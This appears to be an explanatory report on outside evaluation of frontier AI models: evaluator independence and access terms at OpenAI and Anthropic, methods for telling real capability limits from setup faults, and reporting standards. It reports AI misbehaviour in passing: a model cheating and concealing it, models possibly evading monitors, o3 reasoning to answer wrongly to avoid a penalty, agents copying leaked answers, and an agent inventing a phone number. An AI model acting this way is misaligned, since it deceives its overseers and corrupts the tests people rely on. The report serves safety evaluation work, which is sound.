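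METR says it would need deeper access to assess alignment in future models. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. If a later model showed far fewer of them, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't tell which, because that would require access to the developer's internal systems.

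### Money and future access

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. Taking no payment removes one source of pressure, but developers can still put pressure on METR because it can't study an unreleased model if they refuse to provide it.

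METR lists its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. The evaluations it lists as having "no company involvement" are of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public. Evaluators don't need permission to test such models, so they have less reason to worry about offending the developer.

There is little direct evidence on whether the need for future access has changed evaluators' conclusions, because outsiders can't see a criticism that an evaluator decided not to write. In at least one clear case, though, an evaluator has disagreed with a company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review three weeks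 after Anthropic had announced that it was giving METR much deeper access, so the prospect of losing that access didn't prevent the criticism.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A fee doesn't by itself make an evaluator dependent. A contract that provides 5% of an organisation's income is easier to lose than one that provides 80%, so it helps if evaluators publish the share of their income that comes from the company.

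### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. The table lists their subjects and payment, based on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Organisation | What it will examine | Paid by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment training and controls | Yes |
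| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Yes |
| METR | Dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and whether OpenAI's monitors recognise such behaviour | No |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are sufficient and, in 2027, how it uses the results in release decisions | No |

METR and Transluce may still accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models. The scope of METR's work on monitors was not yet final.

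The four organisations have different degrees of freedom. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI selected the run and agreed what access METR would have, but within those limits METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. If METR finds nothing alarming, that result will apply only to that run, not to OpenAI's other models.

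Goodfire's work is closer to technical help. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's claims from those that supplement the developer's expertise. Goodfire mainly does the second kind, for which independence matters less. Its findings could make a model safer without giving the public an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

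### The terms of Apollo's assessment

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Charnock and colleagues found that the most time any developer had allowed for an outside evaluation was 20 business days, less than a quarter as long. Apollo's staff will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

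Apollo will get relevant code, training data and training records, and will be able to prompt intermediate checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), so it can check more than the final behaviour. For example, a model may allow people to shut it down because it has learned a general tendency to accept human control, or because its developer trained it on the shutdown test itself. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, who argues that only training data can settle whether a model learned to do well on a shutdown test.

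Access covers only the claims, models and periods that Apollo and OpenAI agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but it will be hard to enforce when an embarrassing record also contains a trade secret.

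Apollo will publish two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety and security committee will have access to the full reports and can speak directly to the assessors. This lets people other than OpenAI's managers see the redacted evidence, but they are still part of the organisation.

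The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI officially confirms it in a formal attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. If it has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

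There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But the rule also lets OpenAI block a true statement that Apollo can't prove from the records it is allowed to see. The right to report a refusal makes this less damaging, especially if Apollo can say what the question was about.

### Employee-like access

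After Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. The critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

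Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, calls the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He may be biased against the company, but he knows from experience what outside investigators need from it.

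OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI says in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

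The critics are right about the September promise. An ordinary employee can usually ask a colleague a question without the company first approving that colleague. Mowshowitz agrees, but still welcomes the programme because the partners are credible, the investigations are valuable and OpenAI started it voluntarily. Both judgements seem fair, since the agreements give outsiders much less than Altman said they would get but still far more than a few days with a finished model.

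OpenAI also connects the programme with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI says it agreed there to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the November agreements satisfy that commitment, which is weaker than Altman's own pledge. The accord is voluntary, so a company that interpreted it narrowly would face criticism but no legal penalty. Illinois will require audits by law starting in 2028.

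### Anthropic's terms, before and after October

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools in October. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

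UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR may also describe the nature of a redaction and say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified. As written, these terms are considerably stronger than Apollo's at OpenAI, although each company hosts a team of six.

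These terms apply only to METR, the sole evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. A reader who sees "independently evaluated" in an Anthropic report therefore needs to know the evaluator's tier.

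The earlier terms were also less favourable to METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November, after the new programme had begun, but it belonged to a separate project that started before the programme. Under that project's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

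The public therefore learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, without seeing much of the basis for that conclusion. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so an outside expert who suspects that METR overlooked one can't check.

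Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other developers speed up too. This is a strong reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one to withhold a total or a range that doesn't reveal how Anthropic achieved it. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

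METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which conclusions require them to trust METR's judgement.

### What silence in a report means

A report that mentions no serious problem may mean that the evaluator looked and found none, that it never looked, or that it found one and couldn't say so. These cases justify different levels of confidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain problem, and an evaluator who looks for it would find it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator looked and was free to publish, a report without the problem reduces the chance that it exists to

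(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

Now suppose the developer secretly removes half of all such findings. A model with the problem then gets a clean-looking report 60% of the time instead of 20%, and the chance that the problem exists is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%

If the evaluator never examined the question, the chance stays at 30%. When readers can't tell which case applies, even an honest and thorough evaluation loses much of its value. Marking each redaction would let readers use the 8% figure again for reports without marks, and the developer could still keep its secrets.

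The contract determines whether an evaluator can give readers this information. The most useful terms cover the points below, some of which appear in existing agreements.

| What readers need to know | What the contract should allow or require | Existing example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator examined | A list of models, versions, dates and questions, including questions it couldn't assess | Apollo's reports on OpenAI will include questions it couldn't assess |
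| Whether the developer refused access | A list of refused requests, with the reason for each | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Whether the developer removed anything | A mark for each redaction and a statement of which conclusions depend on it | METR's assessment of Anthropic described all redactions important to its conclusions |
| Whether the evaluator accepts the redactions | A right to dispute them publicly | METR's embedded team at Anthropic has this right |
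| Whether employees' information is missing | A right to report each refused attestation | Apollo has a right to say that OpenAI declined |
| Whether other results exist | A count of all tests and variants, and publication whatever the outcome | Singh and colleagues propose publishing every Arena score |

The developer and evaluator should agree on these terms before testing begins, because a developer that has already seen a bad result has more reason to refuse them. A publication date is also useful, since without one a developer that can't block a report may still delay reviewing it until the model has been on sale for months.

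Even with all these rights, evaluators can report only the gaps they know about. If nobody tells them that an internal test exists, they can't ask for its results or list them as withheld. Reading internal messages and talking to employees whom the developer didn't select can help them learn about such tests. Von Arx says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." A contract can also require the developer to certify that it has disclosed all relevant tests, but the evaluator would have to take that on trust too.

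## How to test whether a finding is about the model

A model that fails every hard task in a test may lack the ability, or something about the evaluation may have held it back. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs evidence that would differ depending on which one is true. The following procedure starts with the cheapest checks:

1. State the claim.
2. Confirm that someone can solve the task.
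3. Read failed and successful runs.
4. Change one constraint at a time.
5. Remove incidental obstacles by hand.
6. Compare the result with a differently built test.
7. Predict a new result and check it.

### Stating the claim and checking the task

A claim has to be specific enough that some result would count against it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the confusion that vague claims cause. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler for about $20,000, and it could compile the Linux kernel. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work finished in days, while critics saw a product well below professional standards. Both could be right, because the experiment is strong evidence that agents can work productively on a well-specified task for two weeks, but weak evidence that they can write production-quality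 software.

The claim also determines which limits count as faults. For example, the limits of ARC Prize's Standard harness are acceptable for a comparison, but they are a fault if the claim is about what Astra can do, because the harness understates it. Stating the claim beforehand prevents the evaluator from choosing an interpretation after seeing the score, though it provides no evidence about the model.

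Next, a person or a model known to be capable should try the task under the same rules. One success shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer, but not that the model under test faced the same task. METR's elicitation guidelines warn that people may rely on a clue the model never receives, or that a website may admit people but block software. Running a capable model in the same harness is a better check for these problems, but there may be no suitable model if the one under test is the strongest available.

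In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used logs from 13 models to look for unsolvable tasks in the airline part of tau-bench. They started with tasks that almost every model failed and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. After checking by hand, they judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, where the score estimates how often a model would solve a task five times out of five.

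Those two averages imply a score of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so nearly all the reliable successes came from the other half. But removing tasks that models fail will raise any score, even if the tasks are merely hard, so the correction depends on how good the reasons are for calling each task faulty. A separate review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones, which gives the correction some support.

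### Reading the runs

A run's log records what the model received, wrote and did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing some runs to read at random and others deliberately. Failures worth reading include those on tasks the model should find easy and those that ended at a token or step limit. Successes that took very few steps are the most suspicious, because the model may have found a shortcut.

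In one worked example, a model attempted 40 hacking challenges from Cybench ten times each and scored unexpectedly low. Researchers read some of the runs and found that the model had sometimes declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then had a language model classify whole runs. On 400 runs that a researcher had labelled, it achieved an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines the share of refusals found with the share of flags that are correct.

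That result applies to refusals, which are fairly easy to recognise, and it depends on one researcher's labels. The review also found a kind of refusal that the original definition had missed, in which models abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable.

Reading transcripts of evaluation runs has exposed both inflated and understated scores. Kirgis and colleagues list web-browsing agents that found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. They also list a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and a hacking test where installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%.

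A fault in a failed run's log may not have caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often the fault appears in failed and successful runs. If a tool error occurs in 60% of both, it probably doesn't explain why some runs failed. If a shortcut appears only in failed runs, it hasn't inflated the score. Even a large difference in rates can mislead, because harder tasks may produce both more tool errors and more failures.

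### How well automated readers do

Some runs are too long for people to read in full, so evaluators use language models as scanners. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) compared two scanners with human reviewers. One flaw they looked for was access to the answer. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce published research, GPT-5.4 took a chart's labels from the plotting code and reported them without running the required analysis.

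The table shows what share of the flaws confirmed by people each scanner found, and what share of its flags were correct.

| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4: flaws found | GPT-5.4: flags correct | Sonnet 4.6: flaws found | Sonnet 4.6: flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can see the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Easily guessed answer | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
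| Broken tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Broken tools can easily make a capable model look incapable, and both scanners did badly at detecting them. About five in six of GPT-5.4's flags were wrong, partly because it often treated the need to install missing software as a fault, although this is an intended part of CORE-Bench. The rates are also imprecise because reviewers confirmed only ten cases of broken tools. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 74% rate runs from 42% to 100%.

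The human labels have weaknesses too. Reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled these runs, which may have increased agreement. They sometimes disagreed about what counted as a flaw and may have missed some. Neither people nor scanners can find a fault that leaves no trace in the log, such as an error in hidden scoring code.

Mohl and colleagues also calculate how many clean runs it takes to rule out a common flaw. If a flaw affects 5% of runs and a human reader notices it 80% of the time, each run has a 4% chance of revealing it. About 75 runs without a confirmed case then rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. A scanner that catches half of the cases needs about 120 runs. Sonnet 4.6, which catches 17% of broken-tool cases, would need about 350, and someone would still have to check all the false alarms.

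Scanners found more of the flaws in the tau-bench study, where they had the airline's policy and the answer key. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, while Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and flagged 9 sound ones. An evaluator who deleted every flagged task would therefore have discarded good evidence.

Critics could object that log analysis only replaces one unreliable judge with another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. The results for broken tools show that even this easier task can produce serious errors. It seems best to use scanners to choose which runs people read, and not to change scores based on a scanner's output alone.

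A success through an unexpected shortcut still counts if the claim is only that the model can get past that particular test. It may not support a claim about similar work elsewhere, because the shortcut may not exist there.

### Which failures would more work fix?

METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily further work would fix them. A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on nearly any task. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. METR adds a middle category, tradeoffs, for failures with an easy fix that might cause problems on other tasks. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on others.

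| Kind of failure | Examples | While tuning | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Refusing; a crashed tool; instructions cut off by a bug | Fix it | Fix it and rerun or continue the task, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | Running out of tokens through excessive checking | Try to fix at least the five most important types, or decide to treat them as spurious | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to treat it as spurious |
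| Real | Misunderstanding a technical concept; forgetting the goal | Make an honest attempt to improve it | Leave it as a failure |

Counting a refusal as a success is generous, because the model might have failed later in the task. That may suit an evaluator who would rather overestimate a dangerous capability than miss it, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model succeeds.

The guidelines suggest three signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious: it happens repeatedly, it usually goes in the same direction, and an attentive person without specialist knowledge could notice and correct it. A model that always gives up with most of its budget left probably has a habit that a little training could change, whereas one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the remaining work is more likely to have poor judgement.

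People can disagree about how to read these signs, because METR sets no exact limit on how much work counts as a simple fix, and someone who expects the model to be capable will tend to call more failures spurious. METR therefore suggests giving each failed run a written explanation that outsiders can check. It also warns that excluding or rerunning spurious failures should never lower the total score much, since a large drop would suggest manipulation.

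When reviewers can't agree on whether some failures are spurious, an evaluator can report the score both ways. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, 12 failures are clearly spurious, and reviewers disagree about another 8. If spurious failures count as successes, the score is 62% if the disputed 8 are treated as real failures and 70% if they are treated as spurious.

### Changing one constraint at a time

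Evaluators can use experiments to test the causes they suspect from the logs. To find out whether a time limit caused the failures, they can raise the limit and keep everything else the same, including the model version, tasks and grader. They should also rerun the tasks with the original limit, because a second attempt may succeed by chance. If the model does clearly better with the higher limit than in the rerun, the limit was at least part of the cause. For token budgets, evaluators can get much of this information from one set of long runs by plotting score against budget.

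A constraint may matter even if removing it alone makes no difference, because another constraint may also be keeping the score down. Suppose a harness deletes old messages and also stops each attempt at 2 million tokens. Either change alone might leave the score at 0 of 20, because with a higher token limit the model still loses access to its earlier findings, and with the old messages kept it still runs out of tokens. Making both changes might raise the score to 9 of 20.

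An evaluator who sees no effect from single changes should relax every suspected constraint at once. If the score rises, restoring the constraints one at a time will show which ones matter. If it doesn't, a limit in the model becomes more likely, though a constraint nobody suspected could still be responsible.

### When people may help

Some obstacles have little to do with the ability under test, and the quickest fix is for a person to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues allow this in what they call open-world evaluations, where an agent works on a long task in a realistic setting and researchers study its logs closely. In their first one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether it could handle the certificates, forms and review process. They did two dry runs first to find faults in the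 setup.

The agent submitted the app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them because of infrastructure or Apple's policies. For example, the harness crashed once, and Apple prevents software from approving certain security prompts. The researchers acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call. The fifth intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. After a reminder, it found another stored key by itself and carried on.

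Kapoor and colleagues consider this last failure a problem of memory management rather than a capability gap. It would probably count as a real failure under METR's guidelines, which include difficulty using earlier information in that category. METR's view seems better if the claim is that an agent can publish an app without supervision, since keeping track of information for ten days is part of that job. If the claim is only that the agent can handle Apple's forms, the lost login matters less.

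The main objection to helping the model is that the helper may supply the skill it lacks. Kapoor and colleagues accept that help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved, and recommend recording when, why and how people intervened. Evaluators can also ask whether the helper needed to understand the task. Rewriting a rejected privacy policy requires knowledge of app publishing, but restarting a crashed program doesn't. Hints are harder to judge, because even "Look at that file again" may tell the model which of fifty files contains the mistake. Evaluators should therefore report separately what the model did alone, with incidental help, and with hints.

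Rules about human help can also change how the model behaves. The researchers told the agent that they would judge it partly on how much avoidable human input it needed. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking. The researchers found this only by reading the logs, and they think their instructions may have encouraged it.

### A second test and a prediction

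A different test is useful if it doesn't share the suspected fault. If the suspected fault is in the harness, running another benchmark in the same harness won't help. When two largely independent tests give similar results, a fault in either one is a less likely explanation for those results. But both may still share a hidden problem, such as tasks the model saw in training.

Disagreement is harder to interpret because the tests may measure different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on tau-bench's airline tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when customers pressed for something the policy forbade. The equal scores can still be correct, but they are poor evidence that the two models would cope equally well with difficult customers.

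An evaluator who reads enough logs can nearly always find an explanation that fits them. Using the explanation to predict results on new tasks is a stricter test, especially if the evaluator writes the prediction down before running them. A correct prediction supports the explanation only to the extent that competing explanations would have led to a different prediction. For example, if the model failed because earlier parts of the task no longer fit in its context window, it should do well on new tasks that are just as difficult but short enough to fit. If it lacks the necessary skill, it should fail those too.

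METR's guidelines suggest two longer-term checks. Another team can try to improve the model's performance substantially, and the evaluator can later compare forecasts with what agents achieve. Either check could reveal a missed capability, but perhaps only after someone has relied on the original finding.

### What a negative result is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed test should change an evaluator's mind. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let *d* be the detection power, the chance that the test shows the capability if the model has it, and *f* the chance of a positive result if it doesn't. After a negative result, the probability that the model has the capability is

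π(1 − *d*) / (π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*))

Suppose π is 30% and *f* is 5%. With a detection power of 60%, a negative result leaves

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 15%

| Detection power | Probability after a negative result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 84% |
| 95% | 2% | 89% |

Detection power has little effect here on how to interpret a success, but a large effect on how to interpret a failure. The starting probability also matters. Someone who started at 60% would still be at 39% after a negative result from the weaker test.

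The most direct way to estimate detection power is to run the test on models that are known to have the capability, such as models in which researchers have deliberately hidden a skill. If the test detects the skill in 9 of 12 such models, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 95%. In the example above, the probability that the model has the capability despite a negative result could then be anywhere from 2% to 20%. This range may be too narrow, because deliberately hidden skills differ from those that a poor setup conceals.

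Extra runs raise detection power only up to a point. If *b* is the chance that something in the setup blocks every run, and *p* is the success rate of a capable model when nothing blocks it, then for *n* independent runs

*d* = (1 − *b*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

With *b* at 20%, detection power can't exceed 80% however many runs the evaluator does, and a negative result can't bring the probability below about 8%. Checking the task, reading logs and changing constraints all reduce *b*. But any estimate of *b* is partly a guess, because evaluators can't count the faults they haven't found.

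### When a model recognises a test

A low score may reflect broken tools or a small budget rather than limited capability. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty.

A model can recognise a test without underperforming in it. OpenAI cites an Apollo Research test that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform. In that test, 52% of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model recognised an alignment evaluation, compared with 0% of the comparison samples, yet it still scored between 99.6% and 100%. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't underperform there, but it can't show how the model would behave in a test it took more seriously.

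Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because a success demonstrates capability whether or not the model knows it is being tested. This reasoning doesn't apply to failures, so if a low score matters for safety and the model showed signs of recognising the test, the evaluator should be less confident that the capability is missing.

### Forty failures out of forty

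Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim that a model can repair at least a quarter of software projects that produce reports with wrong totals, using 20 million tokens and ordinary software tools. Engineers usually need about ten hours for each repair. The model attempts 40 of these projects once each and fails every time. If its true success rate were 25%, the chance of 40 independent failures would be about 1 in 100,000. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and either the model falls short of the claimed ability or something in the setup is preventing it from succeeding.

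Two engineers repair all eight of the projects they try, and the grader accepts a known solution to each of the 40 projects, so the tasks are solvable. But the engineers used their own computers, so the model's harness could still be causing the model's failures.

The evaluator reads 15 of the failed runs and some successful runs on shorter tasks. Suppose that in 13 of the failures, the model starts the project's own checks, the harness stops them after ten minutes, and the model submits a repair it couldn't test. On the shorter tasks, the checks finish in time. The problem is easy to spot and happens the same way each time, so these failures look spurious.

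Doubling the token budget alone leaves the score at zero. Raising only the time limit, from ten minutes to an hour, increases the score to 17 of 40, and restoring the original limit returns the score to zero. In four of the remaining failures, an expired software licence had stopped the model. After staff renew the licence, two of those four runs succeed, so the evaluator records 17 successes without help and 19 with it. The model also solves 5 of 12 similar tasks that another team built for a different harness.

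Finally, the evaluator predicts that under the old ten-minute limit the model will repair some new projects whose checks are quick, but none whose checks are slow. It repairs 4 of 10 with quick checks and 0 of 10 with slow ones. The time limit caused the original score of zero. The model meets the claim, and its capability may be higher than its score of 17 of 40.

Suppose instead that in the same 15 logs the checks finish, the model never refuses, and it usually submits with more than half its tokens left. Each project has several faults that partly hide one another. The model finds one, then explains away the evidence of the others, in a different way each time. Submitting early could be a habit, so the evaluator tells the model to recheck every total before it submits. The model does this and still misreads what it finds, which makes a real limit more likely.

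A larger budget, a longer time limit and a different harness each leave the score at zero. All three together give 1 success in 40. Removing a few licence problems by hand adds no successes. When staff tell the model that a second fault exists, it repairs 11 of 20 projects. These successes don't count towards the claim, because the hint supplied the missing step, but they suggest that the model's difficulty is in noticing the other faults.

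Another team's test uses simulated power networks, and engineers grade the answers. The model finds 14 of 15 single faults but only 1 of 15 pairs of faults that hide each other. The evaluator then predicts that the model will repair new long projects with one fault and fail short ones with several. The model repairs 8 of 10 long projects and none of 10 short ones. Because it succeeds on most of the long projects, it is less likely to be deliberately failing long tasks, though it could be underperforming more selectively.

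If the evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the claim is true and gives the first test a detection power of 60%, the 40 failures reduce the probability to about 15%. If the whole investigation has a power of 95%, the probability falls to about 2%. The 95% is a judgement, but it gains some support two months later, when a newer model solves 24 of the 40 tasks in the same final setup. The evaluator can reasonably conclude that the original model falls short of the claim under the stated conditions. Nobody fine-tuned the original model, so the result doesn't rule out success with further training.

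## Reporting what an evaluation can and cannot show

The conclusion about the 40 failed repairs includes the conditions it depends on. If a news story shortens it to "the model can't repair software", readers won't learn that nobody fine-tuned the model. People tend to copy the sentence that contains the result without the methods section, so that sentence should include the most important conditions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is Canadian government guidance, also recommends stating an evaluation's intent and the contexts of use it should inform.

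### Five statements about a capability

Suppose an outside evaluator has ten working days and ordinary customer access to test a model, K, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, the evaluator can make one of five statements.

| Statement | Evidence it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model did it | A success that someone has checked for cheating, leaked answers and human help | K exploited a planted flaw in 18 of 40 small programs |
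| It didn't do it under these conditions | Completed and correctly graded attempts, with a record of the version, harness, budget and number of runs | K took over none of 20 simulated company networks with 10 million tokens each |
| It probably can't do it, under stated assumptions | In addition, solvable tasks, serious elicitation, a budget that fits the claim, and high detection power | Not justified for the networks, because the evaluator tried only one harness and one budget |
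| The test couldn't tell | A known fault that leaves both answers plausible | The phone simulator crashed in 9 of 12 runs, and K failed the other 3 |
| Nobody examined the matter | A list of what the evaluator left out, with reasons | The evaluator had no time to test attacks on factory equipment |

In 20 attempts, K took over none of the networks. An evaluator who concludes that K probably can't take over such networks is predicting the outcome of attempts that nobody has made, including attempts by people with better tools. The evaluator can make that prediction only by naming the assumptions it depends on.

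An evaluator shouldn't report a failed measurement as a score of zero. If the nine crashed phone runs are counted as failures, readers will think K had 12 fair chances when it had three.

Evaluators can easily forget to mention what they didn't test, because it doesn't appear in the results. They can solve this by including a short list headed "Not tested", if their contract allows them to publish one.

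Reports should also give some detail about successes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour, and the maximum usually reflects the most worrying output. For example, a model that gives 49 useless answers about a pathogen and one dangerous answer would have a reassuringly low mean score.

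### Three reporting standards

STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 ends with a list of six items for outside evaluations of the most advanced systems on tasks where their ability to act as agents matters.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, covers automated benchmark tests in NIST AI 800-2. It published an initial draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since. In November it asked for comments on a separate draft about uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

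DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) describes what the benchmark draft says about budgets and settings, and the news site Executive Gov covers the draft's advice on statistics. The table compares the three standards.

| Item | OpenAI's list | NIST's draft | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a ceiling or tests safeguards | Objectives, and benchmarks that fit them | The threat, and which scores would rule a capability in or out |
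| Content | Enough about the tasks to show which skills they test | What the benchmark measures | Number and type of items, with an example |
| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Settings such as reasoning effort and temperature | Exact version, how it differs from the released one, and active safeguards |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, retries, time and cost | A fixed limit, for example 500,000 weighted tokens | Maximum tokens or time, for full credit |
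| Elicitation | Harness choices, and how closely the setup fits the claim | Methods for improving performance | Prompts, sampling, tools and any fine-tuning |
| Validity checks | Cheating, refusals, contamination, evaluation awareness and sandbagging | Contamination, using marker text hidden in the test | Quality control of grading, and the extent of refusals |
| Sampling noise | Not listed | Confidence intervals or standard errors | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |

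The 500,000-token limit in NIST's draft is an example, meant to make comparisons fair. It would be too low for estimating what a model can do on long tasks, since AISI found that some cyber tasks need more than 10 million tokens.

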